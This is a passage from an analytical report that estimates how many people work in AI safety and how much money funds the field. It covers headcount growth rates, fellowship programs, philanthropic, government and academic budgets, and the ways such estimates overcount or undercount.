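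Suppose list A has 200 people from staff pages, list B has 150 authors of safety papers, and 60 people appear on both. List A then contains 60 of the 150 authors, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of everyone else in the field, the field has 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 people. The lists contain 290 different people, so 210 would be missing from both.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for AI safety. Staff pages include policy workers, who rarely publish at machine-learning conferences, and conference papers include academics who don't belong to a safety organization. This makes the overlap smaller than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too high. Suppose a field has 300 researchers and 300 policy workers. List A contains 40% of the researchers and 80% of the policy workers, or 360 people. List B contains half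 the researchers and no policy workers, or 150 people. About 60 people would be on both lists, and the formula would give an estimate of 900 people when the true total is 600.

People who are hard to find by any method, such as a company engineer with a generic job title and no publications, are likely to be missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Estimating the numbers of technical researchers, policy workers and company staff separately could reduce both problems, but the formula would still leave out any group that neither list covers.

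The lists must also cover the same date and use the same definition of the field, and names must be matched correctly between them. In the first example, if different spellings hid 15 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 500 to 667. List B might also include people who wrote one safety paper and then returned to other work. They would enlarge the list without adding much to the overlap, so the estimate would again be too high.

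### Growth rates and doubling times

Nobody has made a combined count like the one above for an earlier year, so estimates of growth rely mostly on McAleese's work. Two formulas turn a pair of counts into an annual growth rate and a doubling time:

annual growth rate = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

McAleese counted about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The count doubled in three years, which is an annual growth rate of about 26%, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.

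McAleese calculated his published technical growth rates differently. He fitted an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, to the field's size in each year from 2010 to 2025. This uses all the data instead of only the first and last counts. The table compares his fitted rates with those calculated from his two counts, treating the counts as three years apart.

| Measure | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
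|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Technical organizations, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Technical FTEs, 300 to 600 | 2022–2025 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Non-technical FTEs, 100 to 500 | 2022–2025 | 71% | 1.3 years |
| All FTEs, 400 to 1,100 | 2022–2025 | 40% | 2.1 years |

McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical headcount well, and he gave its growth rate as about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth rate isn't constant. Adding 50 people is 50% growth in a field of 100 but 10% in a field of 500. The 30% could be an average or the rate at one point on the line, so it shouldn't be used to calculate a doubling time. McAleese published the notebook behind his graphs, so readers can check there how he got the figure.

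He also cited as evidence of growth the number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or about 88% a year. Some of these people were probably already studying AI policy and added the tag as it became better known, so the number of people doing the work may have grown more slowly.

### Why the growth rates disagree

The fitted curve covers a long period of slow growth that the two counts leave out. The rows of McAleese's technical table imply about 50 FTEs in 2010, 154 in 2020 and 604 in 2025, which is growth of 12% a year in the first ten years and 31% a year in the next five. A single exponential curve through all those years gives one growth rate for both periods.

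McAleese also changed his data between the two counts. The 2025 list includes many organizations that already existed in 2022 but were not in his earlier table. Adding up everything on the newer list that had been founded by 2022 gives a much larger starting point, and therefore slower growth:

| | 2022 figure in the 2022 count | 2022 figure from the 2025 list | 2025 figure from the 2025 list | Annual growth within the 2025 list |
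|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | About 300 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical FTEs | About 100 | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| All FTEs | About 400 | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |
| Technical organizations | 20 | 39 | 66 | 19% |

The largest change is in non-technical work, where growth drops from 71% a year to 18%. Much of the apparent fivefold increase since 2022 therefore comes from better searching and a wider definition. Comparing the 20 technical organizations on the old list with the 66 active ones on the new list would also overstate growth, at 49% a year, because 39 of the organizations on the new list had been founded by 2022.

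Coverage also narrowed in one respect, because the 2025 list has no equivalent of the 2022 row for about 80 independent and other researchers. Excluding them would reduce the 2022 figure to about 220 and raise estimated technical growth from 26% to 40% a year.

The lower rates from the 2025 list are also seriously flawed, because they use each organization's present staff for every past year. This overstates past headcounts and hides any growth within organizations. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Starting from 30 instead of the 56 implied by his table would raise average growth over the next decade from 27% a year to 35%, although the reader may have used a narrower definition.

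The same assumption creates a false slowdown at the end of the series. The summed rows show technical FTEs growing by 71% in 2021, 46% in 2022, 35% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. One reader thought the graphs looked more like S-curves, which level off, than exponential curves. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September 2025, when some of that year's organizations had not yet been founded.

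Established organizations never grow in this data, so all the growth has to come from new ones. The list has 15 technical organizations founded in 2024 but only five founded in 2025. The 2025 count covers only nine months, but scaling it up to a full year would still give only about seven, so the incomplete year can't explain the full drop. New organizations tend to be small at first and hard to find, so an estimator should wait a year or two before concluding that fewer are starting.

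Leaving out closed organizations makes growth look faster. McAleese's technical table includes three that closed in 2024, with 25 FTEs between them. If he had deleted them from every year, his estimate of technical growth since 2022 would have been 19% a year instead of 16%. His non-technical table has no column for closures, so a policy group that was active in 2022 and then shut down could be missing from both years.

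These problems make it hard to choose a single growth rate. A reasonable estimate for technical work is 20% to 30% a year, because the 16% figure leaves out growth within organizations and the higher rates depend on counts with different coverage. For non-technical work, the possible range of 18% to 71% is too wide to give a useful doubling time. A better estimate would require separate staff numbers for each organization in 2022 and 2025, perhaps from archived team pages, with the same definition applied to both years.

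### How the 2022 forecast turned out

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he later counted 604. He describes this as an error of about 20%, which is the gap of 120 divided by the actual count. The count was 25% higher than the forecast.

In his model, there were about 200 technical researchers in 2022, after growth of about 28% a year since 2000. The 2025 list implies 386 FTEs for 2022, nearly twice as many, so his starting point was wrong. Technical growth within that list has since been 16% a year. Even if the true rate was somewhat higher, the forecast may have been too low mainly because the first list left out so many organizations, rather than because the field grew faster than he expected.

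A fair test would have used the same rules for finding organizations in 2022 and 2025. McAleese's older model also predicted 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, which offers another chance to run such a test. Growing from 604 in September 2025 to 1,000 three years later would require growth of about 18% a year. If a new count reaches 1,000, interpreting the increase will still require knowing how many of the added people work at organizations that the 2025 list missed.

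### Training programs as a check

Training programs' admissions records provide a plausibility check on the headcounts. MATS is the most useful example because it is large and has published figures for several years. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 63 participants and 20 mentors. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, according to an analysis of its selection process, and had around 100 mentors per cohort. The number of places therefore grew by about 29% a year over roughly two and a half years.

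Applications grew much faster than the supply of researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argues that the field needs more people to start organizations, says that applications from prospective MATS fellows grow 80% a year and applications from mentors 120%, while "deployed research talent" grows only 25%. That last rate is close to the 21% and 26% from McAleese's technical figures. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent, because Ryan Kidd of MATS gave McAleese data on organizations.

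Measuring the field's growth by applications would badly overstate it. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* noted that the MATS acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% of first-stage applicants. Many of the people turned away may never work on safety, and those who apply several times are counted more than once.

The number of MATS alumni provides a check on McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that the program has had 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 360 people, equal to 59% of McAleese's count. One program could have trained that much of the technical field, but more likely his list misses many alumni or the 80% is too high.

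Some of the missing people may be independent researchers. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an older survey, 49% of alumni said they were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. A headcount by organization would miss most of that second group. If 29% of the 446 fellows still worked independently, they would number about 130. Some alumni work on policy, so they belong in the non-technical total.

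The annual intake also suggests that McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs is too low. MATS has run about two cohorts a year, judging by their numbering. Two cohorts of 120 would bring in 240 people, and about 190 would stay in safety if the 80% rate held. But at growth rates of 21% to 26%, the 604 would increase by only about 130 to 160 a year. MATS alone could supply more people than that, and others are hired directly or trained elsewhere. Some of this gap is expected, because some fellows already work in the field when they join and other researchers leave it.

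The figure for how many fellows stay in the field needs the most caution. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. He calls the result directional because he had no formal definition of safety work and relied partly on AI tools to extract the data. People who list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn may also be more likely to have stayed in the field.

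MATS's own survey has a similar bias. Only 123 alumni answered it in 2025, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The survey's categories also overlap. In one cohort, all four respondents count as working at both an AI safety organization and a frontier lab, so adding the two groups would count each person twice.

Adding up the intake of several programs creates more double counting. Clay found that 21.5% of the people in his dataset had done at least one other fellowship. The strongest links he lists between programs include 43 cases of someone attending two of the nine programs, and 13 of these were people who attended both GovAI and ERA. An estimator should match fellows by name before adding up the programs.

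Not every fellow goes on to do safety work. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, had taken jobs outside the safety teams at frontier companies. Even with a job description, it can be hard to tell whether a job counts as safety work. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three people said they worked on capabilities, but one of them described the work as "Alignment and pretraining".

New company programs will make intake harder to measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a program running from September 2026 to February 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that Anthropic is expanding its four-month program, with new cohorts due to begin in late September. Neither article gives the number of fellows. Anthropic's program also has tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance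 of machine-learning systems, so counting its safety fellows would require a separate figure for each track.

Each fellow's training also adds only a fraction of a full-time equivalent (FTE) to a yearly headcount. The initial MATS program lasts 12 weeks, so 240 fellows a year contribute about 55 FTEs. A one-day count during the summer would include 120 people, while a count between cohorts might include none. To measure lasting growth, a program would need to record what each fellow did before joining and check again a year after they finished. It could then count only the people who had moved into safety work and stayed.

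## Adding up philanthropic funding

Many foundations publish the dates, recipients and amounts of their grants, so an estimator can add up donations to AI safety without guessing how many people the recipients employ. Recent totals range from about $100 million for 2024 to an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of that difference is growth, and some comes from changes in what people counted.

### How the method works

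The estimator starts by listing funders, and can easily miss foundations that give to AI safety only occasionally. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for international meetings of scientists about AI risk, but the foundation isn't on the main list of funders described below.

The next step is to collect each funder's grants and select those for AI safety. This takes judgment when a recipient does several kinds of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), for example, uses organizations' websites to assign each of the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for money that year to one or two causes. Organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million, or $30.6 million with those that might have been funded for AI work. The midpoint is about $29.4 million,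 out of the fund's total of $34.2 million.

The estimator then assigns each grant to a year, which could be the year the funder promised the money, paid it or expected the recipient to spend it.

Finally, the estimator avoids double counting by removing money that one funder passed to another. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. But the estimator can also remove too much. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) points out that an earlier analysis seemed to drop every grant from the charity evaluator GiveWell that Open Philanthropy had helped fund. If Open Philanthropy supplied $4 million of a $10 million grant, dropping the whole grant would also leave out $6 million from other donors.

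### Estimates up to 2024

The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up organizations' budgets rather than donors' gifts. It found that spending nearly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, but McAleese later cited the 2017 figure as about $9 million. The budgets also included researchers at companies, at roughly $300,000 each, so the total was not purely philanthropic.

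McAleese added up donors' gifts in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. He analyzed the main funders' grant databases and counted research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, but not work on fairness, privacy or jobs. For 2023 he attributed about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to SFF and $4.3 million to LTFF, together about $80 million.

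McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid double counting. He also left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Including it would have made that year's total many times larger, although the institute could not have spent the money on research that quickly.

The New York Times used McAleese's work in a 2025 article, reprinted in DT Next as *Future-proofing*, which put global spending on reducing existential risk from AI at "a little over $100 million" in 2024. "Global" is too strong, because his chart mainly covers the major funds. He warned that it leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, many individual donations and company spending, so the total is probably too low.

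### The 2026 funder bulletin

The most detailed recent list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people propose projects and donors fund them. The bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition lists 13 funders, with figures that are often best guesses from public information. The last column of the table summarizes the basis for each 2026 figure, and the totals are sums of the rows.

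| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Statements by the funder |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
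| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Goal in a job posting |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess, with no awards announced from its 2026 calls |
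| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Ten months of grants, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million | One year's share of a pledge of €50 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Ten months of donations, scaled to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly LTFF | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money left when LTFF closed |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

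The estimated total has changed less between editions than the estimates for individual funders. In the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the 2026 figures were $350 million for Longview, $30 million for SFF and $20 million for Lightcone Commons. By the November edition, Longview's figure had fallen by $150 million, the other two had more than doubled and Astralis had been added. Without AISTOF and LTFF in either edition, the total rose from $541 million to $550 million for 2025 and from $1.78 billion to $1.81 billion for 2026. The total changed little mostly by luck, because large errors in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

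### Checking the largest entries

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half the 2026 total. For 2025, Manifund counted $409 million by adding the public grants from Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324 million) and its fund for global catastrophic risk opportunities ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organizations). That description doesn't mention AI policy, which may explain part of the gap.

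For 2026, the public database would have been badly misleading. By mid-October it showed $287 million for the two funds together, but Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund found three large grants missing:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research lab
- $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

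A database's total for a given year can also change after the year ends. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the 2025 figure for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had redated or reclassified some grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the database might be missing as much as half of 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

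The expected $1 billion is more reliable. Coefficient wrote in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work alone, and it reported its biosecurity grants separately, although Manifund describes the money as being for catastrophic risks in general, which could include pandemics. It is unclear whether the sum includes investments in for-profit AI companies. Coefficient normally donates the shares from such investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so an estimator would have to avoid counting them as gifts to both causes.

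The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also defenses against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Manifund cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs, including curing diseases. That is less than Manifund expects it to give for AI alone.

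Longview advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves is theirs. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* based its summer figure of $350 million on a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It doubled the increase to cover a full year, assuming that donors would give as much in the second half of the year and that the whole increase was new money.

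The second assumption is doubtful. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so those two years could account for nearly all of the $89 million, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The old total may therefore have been incomplete, and some of the jump may have been a correction. The November figure of $200 million is only a target, and Longview no longer publishes it.

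Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m", but this covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. According to a job posting, it had "mobilized" over $60 million by August, and aimed to reach about $100 million by the end of 2026 and to make $100 million in grants in 2027. If Astralis raises the money in one year and grants it in the next, Manifund's table lists much of it in the wrong year.

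SFF's 2026 entry is firmer because SFF has published its recommendations. Its main round came to $63 million, far above its own estimate of $14 million to $28 million. But recommendations are not final. SFF has lowered the total since announcing it, and it withdrew one researcher's grant because of his public statements. The entry also covers every cause SFF supports, although about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI.

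A stricter count for 2026 would use only grants that funders have named or included in published totals. The two Coefficient funds and the three missing grants come to $527 million, SFF's main round to $63 million, BlueDot's grants to $9 million, Manifund's to $7 million and the Transformative AI Fund's to under $1 million. These total about $607 million, a third of the expected $1.85 billion. Much of the rest may be real, but outsiders can't yet check it grant by grant.

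### Overlaps and omissions

Some of the money appears in more than one row of the table. LTFF put about $2 million of its remaining funds into Lightcone Commons, so both rows include that sum. AISTOF made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. Coefficient gave BlueDot, which trains people for the field, a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and some of this may pay for BlueDot's own grants.

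Even if all of BlueDot's expected $11 million came from Coefficient, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 figure. Manifund is therefore probably right that double counting doesn't change the total much. Gifts from Longview's clients to other funds on the list could add to the overlap, but Longview doesn't publish enough detail to check.

The omissions are harder to measure. Manifund leaves some known funders out of its table, including the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.1 million in grants for 2025. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, publishes no annual total. Private gifts from individuals may never appear in any database.

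Funders may also not give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

### Commitments and payments

A funder commits money when it promises a grant, but it may pay over several years, and the recipient may spend the money even later. Most of the large figures in Manifund's table are commitments or plans.

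Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting the grant when it is committed adds $68 million to the 2026 total and nothing to the next two years. Counting payments instead adds about $22.7 million to each year, assuming equal annual installments. The same choice affected older totals. McAleese explains that multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, made Open Philanthropy's giving seem to swing from year to year.

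When commitments are growing quickly, they run well ahead of spending. Coefficient committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and expects at least $1 billion in 2026. Suppose that its recipients spend every grant evenly over three years, starting in the year of the commitment:

spending in 2026 = ($168 million + $351 million + $1,000 million) ÷ 3 = $506 million

This is only half the amount committed in 2026. The calculation leaves out grants from before 2024, some of which may still fund work, and some grants last only a year. Even so, $1 billion is the wrong figure for how much work donors are paying for this year.

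The 2017 estimate made a similar adjustment, assuming that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because universities take months to process new money.

Recipients' announcements show the same delay. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made to the research nonprofit in 2025 by Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the following year, so most of the spending would come after 2025. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to its donors' totals would also count the money twice.

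Some commitments are never paid. The FTX Future Fund shut down in November 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency company it belonged to, went bankrupt. McAleese counted about $32 million in the fund's AI safety grants up to August of that year and excluded later grants because recipients had to return many of them. The best way to check commitments is to compare them with what recipients spent. Nonprofits report their annual expenses in tax returns, but these are published too late to check the 2026 figures.

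### How much of the increase is growth

These are the main published totals and what each one counts. The figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are sums of the sources' entries.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Budgets for work on existential risk from AI, including company researchers |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2023 | About $80 million | AI safety giving by Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF, according to McAleese |
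| 2024 | A little over $100 million | McAleese's estimate, as reported in the press |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund's list, including some giving to other causes |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Manifund's expectations, many based on plans |

In this table, funding grew more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, but Coefficient alone reported committing $168 million in 2024, more than McAleese's estimate for the whole world that year. Coefficient's figure counts security and fieldbuilding, which McAleese's narrower definition may exclude. It may also include grants that were not in the public database when he updated his overview.

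A fairer comparison uses the same funders in both years. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million, SFF gave $41 million, Longview directed at most about $30 million and LTFF gave around $5 million, for a total of $244 million. In 2025 the total for the same four was $447 million, again using Coefficient's own figure, an increase of about 83%. SFF and LTFF gave less than in 2024, so all of the growth came from Coefficient and Longview.

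The apparent increase of $466 million between 2024 and 2025 therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

| Part of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2024 money from the four funders that was not in McAleese's total | $144 million |
| Growth at the four funders | $203 million |
| Manifund's wider count of Coefficient's grants in 2025 | $58 million |
| Funders with no comparable 2024 figure | $61 million |

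Growth at funders with figures for both years accounts for about 44% of the increase. Differences in coverage and definition, shown in the first row, account for about 31%. The last two rows could include both growth and differences in coverage or definition. The breakdown is approximate because SFF's totals include other causes and some of LTFF's money came from Coefficient.

Better data could make it easier to distinguish growth in funding from differences in what counts as AI safety. *Announcing Trace* describes the first version of Manifund's public grants database, which includes $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. An estimator could use it to add up grants from a fixed group of funders by year, applying one definition throughout. The estimator would need to read the largest grants individually, because AI assigned most of the cause-area labels.

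Manifund also includes its own guesses for funders that don't report their donations. For AISTOF, it has individual records for only 9% of the estimated giving. The database's estimate of AISTOF's 2026 giving is $25 million, while the bulletin's forecast is $40 million. A test of growth should exclude such guesses, or at least show them separately.

The test has to compare grant years within a single version of the database, and leave out the latest year until funders have finished publishing their grants. Comparing two versions would not work. The total had risen to $3.5 billion by 1 November, less than three months after the launch, but part of that increase could be older grants that Manifund had only just found.

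### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table, and the four largest funders gave 94%. The expected shares for 2026 are 54% and 84%.

Another way to measure concentration is to calculate how many funders of equal size would produce the same degree of concentration:

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared share of each funder)

The result is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The 2025 list includes amounts for eight funders, but the funding is as concentrated as it would be with fewer than two equal donors.

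The improvement in 2026 depends on plans that may not work out. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each give half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share would be 65% instead of 54%.

A count of funders also doesn't show which ones share donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz also financed $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's usual donor, provided the other $34 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn both planned to support Lightcone Commons.

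Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from such donors in 2025, more than twice the previous year's amount. This covers all its causes and is about a fifth of the more than $1 billion it directed that year.

Few large donors have entered the field recently. The summer *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long funded AI safety. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has pledged €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. Coefficient is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, although it doesn't know how much will arrive or when.

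The source of new money may matter as much as the amount. If the OpenAI Foundation gives as much as Manifund expects, the field's second-largest donor will have a large stake in a company whose models safety researchers study and criticize. To avoid relying on such donors, Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

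## Adding government, academic and investor money to reach a total

Governments, universities and investors also pay for AI safety work, but their figures are hard to add to those for philanthropic giving. A government publishes a budget for the coming year, a university rarely separates safety from its other research, and a start-up announces funding that it will spend over several years. An estimator has to convert each figure into a yearly amount.

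### Government institutes

In its research allocations for 2025/26, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give its AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million (DSIT, 2025). In longer-term plans from October 2025, it set aside £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain the institute's current operations (DSIT, 2025). That flat sum will buy less each year as prices rise.

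Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute. This appears to be the same £60 million a year over four years, so treating it as an annual budget would give a figure four times too high.

These are plans, and DSIT warns that its actual spending may differ because it may move money between years or programs. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, although this doesn't show that AISI underspent.

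The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Figures for its budget range from $10 million to $100 million because they come from different stages of the budget process.

| Stage | Amount | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation by Congress | Up to $10 million | 2026 |
| Existing base, according to NIST | $11 million | 2027 |
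| President's request | $27 million or $28 million | 2027 |
| Authorization in a House bill, not yet law | $100 million a year | 2027–2029 |

In a letter about the 2027 budget, U.S. House members (2026) wrote that Congress had allocated $10 million to the center for 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. The $10 million is a maximum, because the wording is "up to" $10 million in the statement that accompanied the appropriations law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

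NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of the center's $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. The two documents probably measure the increase from different starting points. NIST's whole AI budget would rise to $73 million, which is $17 million more than in 2026 but $16 million more than the 2026 level adjusted for rising costs.

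The request also shows why multiplying staff by salary underestimates an institute's cost. NIST budgets $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase, for the pay and benefits of 25 FTEs. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, communications and utilities.

The $100 million is further from being spent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to authorize funding for the center. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a November report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, puts the proposed amount at $100 million a year. An authorization only permits funding, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A request isn't a reliable forecast either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D)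 Funding*, Congress gave all five agencies reviewed more for 2026 than the president had requested.

Agencies may also spend less or more in a year than Congress appropriates. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but obligated (legally committed) $38.2 million, about 75%. In 2026 it expected to obligate $70.0 million, more than that year's $56.0 million appropriation, because it could use money left over from earlier years.

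The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026). The article cites a report that the administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If the White House also pays their salaries, the center's budget will no longer cover everyone doing its work.

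The European AI Office enforces rules for AI models and also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so only part of its budget should count as safety spending. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has a research program at CIFAR, a nonprofit research organization, so adding the institute's budget to CIFAR's safety grants could count the same money twice. The totals below exclude both the European office's budget and the Canadian institute's.

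### General public spending on AI

Governments spend far more on using and promoting AI than on making it safe. For example, the £240 million for AISI is 12% of the £2 billion that the UK set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan also funds a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and provides up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT (2026) says will back British companies.

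*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers new US federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 had $7.2 billion in obligated funds and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for nearly 99% of the potential value. The dataset is not limited to safety work, so it would include a contract to analyze drone footage with AI even if nobody working on it studied the risks of AI.

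Spending on AI for science is a similar case. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge 500 times as large as CAISI's 2026 appropriation. Some of the pledged money could pay for safety research, but an estimator would need to identify those projects before counting any of it.

Only part of NIST's $56 million AI budget for 2026 should count as safety spending. A wide count might include its research on measuring the reliability and security of AI systems, but a narrow count would include at most CAISI's $10 million.

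### Universities

Much university research on AI safety has no budget of its own. A professor may spend a third of her time on interpretability while the university pays her salary from teaching income or a general research grant. Her students may have computer science scholarships. None of these payments would be labelled as AI safety spending.

Official budgets are too broad to show how much governments spend on AI safety. For 2025/26, DSIT allocated £8.8 billion, more than half of its research budget, to UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils. The published breakdown gives a figure for each council, such as £640 million for engineering and physical sciences, but has no line for AI safety.

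A few grant programs are easy to trace. The AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. One of its programs, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. DSIT said the fund would give priority to ideas that would not go ahead without its support, which suits a narrow definition that counts only money for work that would not have happened otherwise.

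AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds alignment research. The £15 million is only a rough guide to the project's size, because it doesn't separate the project from AISI's other grants and partners also contribute their own money. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, for a total of $660,000, or $1.32 million if all four receive a second year.

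AISI may pay its grants from its budget, so adding the two could count some money twice. The totals below therefore don't add the grants separately.

Paper counts can be used to estimate the cost of the remaining academic work. The combined headcount included an assumed 402 to 1,608 person-years for the 804 safety papers from 2026 with no visible link to a safety organization or funder. At an assumed $75,000 to $150,000 per person-year, that work would cost $30 million to $240 million. The same method gives $20 million to $150 million for 2025 if two thirds of that year's 744 safety papers had no such link. Company researchers may have written some of these papers, and their pay belongs under companies' internal spending.

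### China

Independent AI safety work in China receives almost no philanthropic money, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. China has 539 billionaires, so the newsletter attributes the shortage mainly to the rules and habits of Chinese philanthropy. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and much of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

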